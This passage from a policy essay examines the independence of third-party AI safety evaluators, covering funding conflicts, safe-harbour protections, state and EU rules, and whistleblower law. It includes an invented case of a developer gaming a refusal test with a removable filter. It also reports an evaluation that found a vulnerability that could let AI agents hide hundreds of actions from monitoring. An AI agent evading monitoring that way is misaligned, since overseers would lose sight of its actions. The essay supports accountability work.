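- If the developer still chooses its evaluator and sends the bill to the fund, it can hire someone more lenient next time.
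- If contributions are voluntary, it can threaten to leave, and the fund would lose a fifth of its income.
- If the administrator chooses the evaluator and the law requires the contributions, the developer has neither option. It can still make the work difficult by restricting access.

The Gujarat experiment can't show whether a fund would work on its own. A fund also needs a way to decide which risks deserve money. If contributing companies control its board, they could deny funding to research they find uncomfortable without naming any evaluator.

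In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said that the problem is partly money and that evaluators need "a viable business model". His point applies to all the alternatives. Rules that forbid evaluators from taking developers' money will leave very few evaluators unless someone else pays them.

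### Testing without a contract

Some researchers test AI models without the developer's invitation. The developer can't cut their fee or edit their report, but it can close their accounts or threaten legal action, for example over its terms of service. Adan and colleagues note that these risks have led to calls for a "safe harbour", meaning a promise or law that protects researchers who test in good faith.

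A safe harbour for researchers has two parts. The legal part prevents an AI company from suing them over honest research. The technical part prevents it from suspending their accounts for sending requests that testing requires, such as repeated attempts to get dangerous instructions out of a model. Researchers need both, because a promise not to sue is of little use if they lose access to the model.

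Researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence held a workshop on outside evaluation in October 2024. According to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024), many of the speakers wanted more protections for outside evaluators. They pointed to software security, where companies already have channels for reporting flaws, legal protections for people who report them and rewards ("bug bounties") for finding them. AI is harder because a model can respond differently to the same request, so a researcher may struggle to show exactly what went wrong and why.

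Deb Raji, who has worked as an AI auditor, told the workshop that auditors lack protection against retaliation. She also complains in Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024) that the companies they audit face little accountability. Protecting auditors doesn't make companies accountable, since a company can ignore criticism without retaliating.

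A better reporting system might help. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes how people who find a flaw now tend to email one company or post about it on social media before somebody else does. The talk proposes a standard form with enough detail for others to reproduce the flaw and judge its urgency. If a researcher found a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) that worked on models from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, one report could reach all four companies.

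Developers reasonably worry that someone who wants instructions for making a virus could claim safe harbour by posing as a researcher. The requests might look the same as a real researcher's. A workable rule would have to define good faith by what people do, such as whether they report the flaw promptly and avoid spreading dangerous details.

A safe harbour would give AI researchers some of the freedom to publish that the Volkswagen testers had, but contracted evaluators would still have to test unreleased models. These evaluators also need protection from retaliation, which is why the Forum's letter mentions lawsuits.

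### What the laws require

American states have begun to regulate evaluators, which they mostly call "independent verification organisations" (IVOs). *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* summarises the American laws and bills. Europe's rules are in the AI Act and a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The White House accord is a voluntary pledge.

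| Measure | What it requires | Which evaluators qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted July 2026) | Large frontier developers undergo an audit of catastrophic risk every year from 2028 | Independent third parties with qualified professionals |
| California SB 813 (September 2026) | IVOs obtain a state designation by 2028, but developers don't have to use one | Organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods |
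| California AB 1405 (September 2026) | AI auditors register with the state by 2029 | Registered auditors |
| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed July 2026) | Large frontier developers undergo an assessment every six months | IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent assessments in certain situations | Independent external evaluators |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Companies pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Any "independent external auditor or evaluator" |

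The summary of the American measures covers who must be assessed and how often. It includes no rule that assigns evaluators to developers, bars developers from paying them, or requires developers to announce when they replace one. The laws' full texts may contain such rules, or regulators may add them before the duties begin. Otherwise, developers will be able to choose and pay their own evaluators, and replace them without announcing it.

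Illinois would then have a system much like New York's emissions tests, where the law requires a test and the customer chooses the garage. The duty is still valuable because it stops developers from refusing all outside evaluation. But it also guarantees demand for audits, and a new audit firm could win business by being lenient. The requirement for qualified professionals would keep out incompetent firms, but competent firms can also be lenient, as the garages and Gujarat's certified pollution auditors were.

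Without a rule on replacing auditors, a developer could drop a critical auditor and still meet a yearly audit deadline. Suppose a developer hires an auditor in January, and in May the auditor says it expects to report that the company's safeguards are inadequate. The developer ends the contract and hires a second auditor, which gives a favourable report in December. Unless the developer must disclose the change, or the first auditor is free to speak, nobody outside would learn about the warning.

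California has started with rules for evaluators but does not require developers to hire one. The designation under SB 813 may help buyers and other states recognise a competent evaluator. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that state assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who backed both laws, has pointed out that independent evaluators' contracts with the companies they evaluate can create a conflict of interest. Governor Gavin Newsom has asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should require embedded evaluators and set standards for an adequate audit.

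SB 813 makes independence part of the designation, so its effect depends on how strictly the state interprets "independence". If the term means only that the developer doesn't own the evaluator, nearly every organisation would qualify. If the state also limits how much income an evaluator may get from one developer, some commercial evaluators might have to find new clients before they could qualify.

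The FRONTIER AI Act would combine a duty to be assessed with a federal licence for evaluators. The government would have some power over lenient evaluators if it could withdraw their licences, as New York did with its garages. But officials would first have to identify them, which requires inspections or repeat tests. Assessments every six months would also keep up with new models better than the yearly audits in Illinois.

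Even six months may be too long between checks on a particular model. *Key Institutional Considerations* argues that a finding should apply only to the version and conditions the evaluator tested, and that an updated version needs a new review. The record should also state what the evaluator left out and how this limits the conclusion. This rule would bar developers from using a favourable report on one version to promote another, as Meta did with its LMArena ranking when it released Llama 4.

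Two other American measures give a government body a larger part in choosing evaluators. A Connecticut law passed in May 2026 created a pilot programme that lets the state select up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against standards the state sets. This comes closest to taking the choice away from developers, though the state selects a group of evaluators rather than assigning one to each company. A federal draft from June 2026 would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, the main licensor of IVOs that assess frontier models for catastrophic risk.

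The EU's AI Act only recommends outside evaluation, but Tech Policy Press reports that the Code of Practice requires developers to have independent assessments in some situations. Independence needs a definition here too. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* announces a report on an EU AI Office workshop about these evaluators' qualifications and independence. The announcement gives no rule on whether a developer may choose and pay its evaluators or must disclose replacing one.

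Badly designed rules could leave the public worse off than no rules. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. A developer sued over a harmful product could cite a licensed evaluator's favourable report as evidence that it had been careful. If the developer had chosen that evaluator for its leniency, the licence would make a weak report look official.

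### The White House accord

The accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 has the weakest terms. The companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to have an outsider assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces bad publicity but no legal penalty.

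CNBC reports that the companies and the administration left open how evaluators should be funded, how much access they should get and whom they should report to. A signatory can therefore choose and pay its own evaluator. Anthropic, for example, cites the accord when explaining its work with outside evaluators. It pays one of them, Accenture, while another, METR, refuses its money.

The pledge is so general that companies could keep it while accepting very different amounts of scrutiny. One developer might give three evaluators several months inside the company and let them publish their findings. Another might hire a consulting firm for a week to review a few documents in private. If the firm objected to what it found, the developer could replace it with another firm the next day and still be working with an independent external evaluator.

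## Withdrawing, reporting or saying nothing

Under the White House accord, an evaluator that catches a developer gaming a test has to decide for itself what to do. Suppose it is testing an unreleased model that refuses every question about dangerous viruses. One of the evaluator's researchers finds a configuration file showing that the refusals come from an extra filter, with a note to remove the filter at launch. The note could be out of date, or the developer could be planning to install a better filter. But if the developer will remove the filter without replacing it, the evaluator is about to publish a result that overstates the released product's safety.

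### What silence is worth

In *Auditor size and audit quality*, DeAngelo (1981) explained why an auditor might resist pressure from a client that pays it. An auditor that already knows a client's books can do the next audit more cheaply than a newcomer, so it expects to profit from keeping the client, and the client can threaten those profits. But an auditor caught favouring one client may, like a rating agency, lose the others too, along with the profits it expects from them. Large firms have more of these profits to lose, so DeAngelo expected them to be more independent.

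In an invented example, a developer pays an evaluator $1 million at the end of each year for five years. At a discount rate of 10% a year, those payments are worth $3.79 million today. The evaluator would lose this client, and so that money, if it reported the filter. If it stays silent and somebody exposes its silence, it loses $30 million.

| Chance of exposure | Expected cost of silence | Silence compared with reporting |
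|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.5 million | $2.29 million better |
| 12.6% | $3.79 million | About equal |
| 15% | $4.5 million | $0.71 million worse |

The break-even chance is the value of the client divided by the cost of exposure, or 3.79/30. This assumes that:

- the evaluator cares only about money
- it certainly loses the client if it reports, and certainly keeps it if nobody exposes its silence
- the whole fee is profit
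- the $30 million is in today's money and covers everything it would lose through exposure, beyond what it would lose by reporting
- reporting has no other costs or benefits

The result depends heavily on these assumptions. If only $200,000 of each payment is profit, the break-even chance falls to 2.5%. If the developer would also sue over the report, costing the evaluator $2 million, it rises to about 19%.

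The $30 million figure is probably too high for most AI evaluators. It assumes about eight other clients of the same size, and there are too few frontier developers for most evaluators to have that many. An evaluator with one other such client has $3.79 million to forfeit, so staying silent would be more profitable unless exposure were certain. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, treats spreading fees over many clients as the key private incentive for good audits, but few AI evaluators have many clients to spread them over.

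DeAngelo's argument also assumes that other clients would leave an auditor that went easy on one of them. A company benefits from a strict auditor if investors trust its accounts more as a result. But a developer that mainly wants to name an outside evaluator in its system card might not mind that the evaluator went easy on a competitor, at least until the public stopped trusting the evaluator.

Some evidence suggests that reputation can outweigh the fear of losing a large client. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) studied how large clients influence the decisions of local audit offices. Among companies that might be in financial distress, the offices were more likely to warn that larger clients might not survive. Larger clients also had smaller accruals, the accounting estimates that give managers room to adjust profits. However, more investors watch large companies, so an auditor that stays silent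 about one may face a higher chance of exposure. An AI evaluator that stays silent about what it saw in a confidential file faces a low chance of exposure, even if the developer is famous.

### When access replaces fees

An unpaid evaluator can make the same calculation with access in place of money. Suppose early access to one developer's models would let a nonprofit publish one useful report a year for five years. If it discounts later reports at 10% a year, the access is worth 3.79 reports today. If exposure would make it lose donors and the trust of other developers, a loss equivalent to 30 reports, the break-even chance of exposure is again 12.6%.

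This kind of silence is easier to justify, because the reports it protects would benefit the public. But a developer that gamed one test may game the next, which would make future reports worth less than the evaluator thinks. If half of them would be worthless because they relied on gamed tests, the access is worth about 1.9 reports and the break-even chance falls to 6.3%.

Deciding one case at a time also makes silence look safer than it is. Suppose the evaluator finds gaming three times, and each silence carries an independent 5% chance of exposure. Silence looks worthwhile each time because 5% is below 12.6%. But the chance of at least one exposure is about 14%, so the evaluator would have done better to report the first case than to stay silent about all three.

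### What a withdrawal tells outsiders

The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* described two ways to respond when an organisation gets worse. People can leave it (exit), or complain and try to change it (voice). An evaluator that withdraws uses exit, and one that challenges the developer or publishes a report uses voice. An evaluator can also use both, by leaving and publishing its reasons.

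A developer has more reason to listen to an evaluator that might leave, but only if the developer would mind losing it. Sam Altman told a conference in November that outside opinions on safety work were going to be "increasingly important and valuable", according to Boise State Public Radio. If he is right, a well-known evaluator has some bargaining power, provided people would hear about its departure.

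How much outsiders would learn from a withdrawal depends on why evaluators usually withdraw. Suppose 10 of 100 developers game their tests. Evaluators withdraw from 8 of those 10, and from 9 of the 90 honest developers for other reasons, such as a shortage of staff. Of these 17 withdrawals, 8 involve gaming, so an outsider who learns of a withdrawal should raise the probability of gaming from 10% to 47%. If evaluators instead withdraw from 27 of the honest developers, only 8 of 35 withdrawals involve gaming, and the probability rises to 23%.

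| What outsiders learn | Probability that the developer games tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the withdrawal is silent | 10% |
| The evaluator withdrew, and 10% of honest engagements also end | 47% |
| The evaluator withdrew, and 30% of honest engagements also end | 23% |
| The evaluator withdrew and gave gaming as its reason | 87% |

The last row assumes that evaluators give this reason for 60% of developers that game tests and, by mistake, for 1% of honest ones. All these rates are invented, since nobody has measured them for AI evaluators, but they show why outsiders learn much more from a reason than from a bare announcement. They also show a drawback of rotating evaluators regularly, which would end many engagements with honest developers. Outsiders would then learn less from a departure unless both sides said who had ended the work and why.

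A silent withdrawal could do more harm if evaluators normally announced their departures. In the first version of the example, evaluators stay with 2 developers that game tests and 81 that don't, so people who heard of no withdrawal would lower their estimate of the probability that a developer games tests to 2.4%. If an evaluator had in fact left without telling anyone, people would still believe 2.4%, when knowing about the departure would have led them to estimate 47%.

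### Staying

An evaluator that stays can sometimes get problems fixed in private. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a test of embedded evaluation from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

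OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. This was a reasonable arrangement for finding security holes, which OpenAI also wanted to close. The case for handling gaming the same way is weaker, because a developer that has gamed a test benefits if nobody corrects the result.

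An evaluator that stays also lends its reputation to the developer. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticizes OpenAI and its evaluators for calling their assessments "collaborations" when OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate and can set different terms for each one. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, but readers can check this criticism against the published terms.

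Staying is easier to defend if the evaluator can tell readers what it could not check, and hard to defend if it delivers a result it knows is wrong. Such a result does more damage from a trusted evaluator than from an unknown one, because more people believe it.

### Leaving

The usual argument against withdrawing is that a laxer evaluator may take over. Hirschman noticed a similar problem. The people who care most about quality are often the first to leave an organisation, which then loses its best critics.

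This argument for staying is weaker when the developer is gaming the tests. Suppose a strict evaluator would detect 6 in 10 serious problems in an honest test, and its lenient successor would detect 1 in 10. If the developer games the test so well that the strict evaluator also detects only 1 in 10, the public loses nothing when the strict evaluator leaves. Staying is more useful if the gaming affects only one of many tests, or if the evaluator could realistically get the developer to stop.

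The successor might also be an honest organisation that doesn't know what happened. AI evaluators could copy the rule that requires a new company auditor to question the previous one before accepting the job.

### Reporting

Public reporting gives outsiders the most information, but the evaluator may be wrong. In the example, the developer might keep the filter in the released product. An evaluator that had accused it of cheating would have harmed an honest company, and fewer people would believe the evaluator's next accusation.

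An evaluator can reduce this risk by publishing what it observed without making claims about the developer's motive. It could write that the version it tested had a filter, that the filter caused the refusals, and that the developer had not confirmed whether customers would get the same filter. The researchers who tested Volkswagen's cars accused nobody, and LMArena published the battle records of Meta's experimental model without accusing Meta of cheating.

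Publishing an accurate report may still break a contract. The configuration file is almost certainly confidential, and an evaluator that publishes it without permission could face a lawsuit from a company with far more money. The developer could also end the contract, close the evaluator's accounts or leave it out of future tests. Any legal protection depends heavily on where the evaluator works.

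### Whether whistleblower laws cover evaluators

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, protects some people who report dangers at AI companies. The relevant section of the state's Labor Code, reproduced by FindLaw, bars developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" for reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law's transparency rules, and from using a contract to prevent such reports. The protection covers reports to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate.

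The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Evaluation providers get no protection from retaliation, even for taking part in a government investigation. Contractors aren't covered either, although a court might treat one who works full-time for a single company as an employee. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also lists consultants and external auditors among those left out. An analysis for the California Legislature described the bill as protecting "employees and contractors", but the enacted section mentions only employees.

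California's general whistleblower law covers employees in every industry who report a violation of the law to a government agency. It therefore seems to stop an evaluator in California from punishing one of its own researchers for reporting a developer, but it doesn't stop the developer from dropping the evaluator.

SB 53 could still help employees expose gaming. It prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. If a developer published the filtered model's result as evidence that the released product was safe, an employee with reasonable cause to believe this could report it to the Attorney General. But the law's whistleblower section would not protect an employee who gave the same evidence to an outside evaluator, because evaluators are not among the permitted recipients.

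The Attorney General is willing to take on a large developer. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, according to ITPro. But the penalty for retaliation is only up to $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53, according to the Institute for Law & AI. An employee can also sue for damages.

European law covers more people. Article 87 of the AI Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*) applies the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. That directive, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), protects self-employed people and those working under contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, as well as employees. Only a human being can be a "reporting person", but the directive also protects the organisation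 that person works for. An evaluator would therefore do better to have a named researcher make the report than to report as an institution.

The directive counts the early termination of a contract, lost business and blacklisting as forms of retaliation. If a person suffers harm after reporting, the law presumes it was retaliation unless the developer proves otherwise. A confidentiality agreement doesn't make the person liable if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach, and nobody can waive these rights.

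| | California's SB 53 | The EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of an outside evaluator | Not covered, unless a court treats them as the developer's employees | Covered if they learned of the breach through their work |
| The evaluator as an organisation | Not covered | Covered when its staff report |
| Telling the public | Not explicitly protected | Protected under certain conditions |
| Confidentiality agreements | Can't block a covered employee's protected reports | Can't block protected reports |

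The directive may still not apply to an evaluator. AIWI, which publishes guidance for AI whistleblowers, says that protection from retaliation depends on having a contract under EU law. An American evaluator working for an American developer would therefore probably not qualify. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, protection for AI Act reports starts in August 2026, but some member states may be late in applying it.

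The report must also concern a breach of EU law, or conduct that defeats the law's purpose. Gaming a voluntary test might not count. The case would be stronger if the developer used the false result as evidence that it was meeting a duty under the AI Act.

A researcher who has a case can take it to the European AI Office. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) describes a secure channel, open to contractors, that accepts confidential and anonymous reports. Anonymity may not help much if only one evaluator saw the file. But the AI Office has powers that an evaluator lacks. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

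### From a private challenge to a public report

The EU directive encourages people to report inside the organisation first if this could work and they don't fear retaliation, but lets them go straight to an authority. In most cases they can go public only if nobody takes appropriate action in time, which usually means three months. Section 10A takes American auditors through a similar sequence in days. An AI evaluator could follow the same order:

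1. It saves the evidence and asks a colleague who hasn't seen the first analysis to check it. In the example, the colleague would test whether the refusals stop without the filter.
2. It asks the developer in writing for an explanation, with a deadline of perhaps five working days. The question should be specific, such as whether customers will get this filter.
3. It asks for a new test of the version the developer intends to release. A developer that made an honest mistake has good reason to agree.
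4. If the answer is inadequate, it takes the evidence to senior managers and the board.
5. If the law may have been broken or people may be in danger, it informs an authority.
6. It publishes the finding, after letting the developer check the text for errors and confidential material. The report includes the developer's explanation.
7. If the developer blocks the report or continues gaming the tests, the evaluator withdraws and publishes that fact with as much of the reason as it can.

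Withdrawal comes last because an evaluator that leaves early gives up the access it needs to find out what happened. It also gives up the threat to leave, which might have persuaded the developer to correct the result.

The order shouldn't be rigid, because a private challenge warns the developer, which could then delete the file or rewrite the note. The directive permits immediate public disclosure if there may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or if going to an authority would risk retaliation or do little good, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence. AI evaluators need similar exceptions. They also need deadlines much shorter than three months, since a developer could release the model and replace it in that time.

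### Terms to agree before the test

An evaluator can take these steps only if its contract allows them. It is most likely to get those terms before testing starts, when an honest developer expects to lose little by agreeing. Once the evaluator has found the filter, the developer knows what the evaluator would publish and has more reason to refuse.

The most useful terms would be:

- **A written statement about the model.** The developer confirms which version it is supplying and how it differs from the one it will release. If the statement is false, the evaluator can show this without having to prove anyone's motive.
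- **Limited redactions.** The developer may remove only listed kinds of information, within a fixed number of days, and can't veto the report. The evaluator may say that redactions exist and how they affect its conclusions, as Apollo may at OpenAI.
- **Notice of the end.** Both sides may announce when the work begins and ends, who ended it and whether they disagreed about the test.
- **Reports to authorities.** Confidentiality doesn't prevent the evaluator or its staff from contacting a regulator. This matters most in California, where the law gives them so little protection.
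- **Secure copies of the evidence.** In the monitoring review, the METR and Redwood researchers worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. An evaluator that withdrew under such terms would leave its evidence behind. A neutral third party could keep a sealed copy.
- **Guaranteed fees or access.** The developer can't cancel them because of a finding.

In the invented example, the last term would change whether the evaluator profits from silence. If the developer had to pay for the first three years regardless of the findings, the evaluator would risk only the last two payments by reporting. These are worth $1.30 million today, so the break-even chance of exposure falls from 12.6% to 4.3%, and silence is no longer profitable if the chance of exposure is 5%. A guarantee of access to the developer's next three models would protect a nonprofit in the same way.

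Developers may have legitimate reasons to resist some of these terms. CNA reports that they worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals, and a sealed copy of their records would add to that worry. But the statement about the model and the notice that the evaluation has ended would reveal almost nothing a competitor could use. An evaluator that can't get even those two terms would know before starting that it might be unable to tell anyone about a gamed test.
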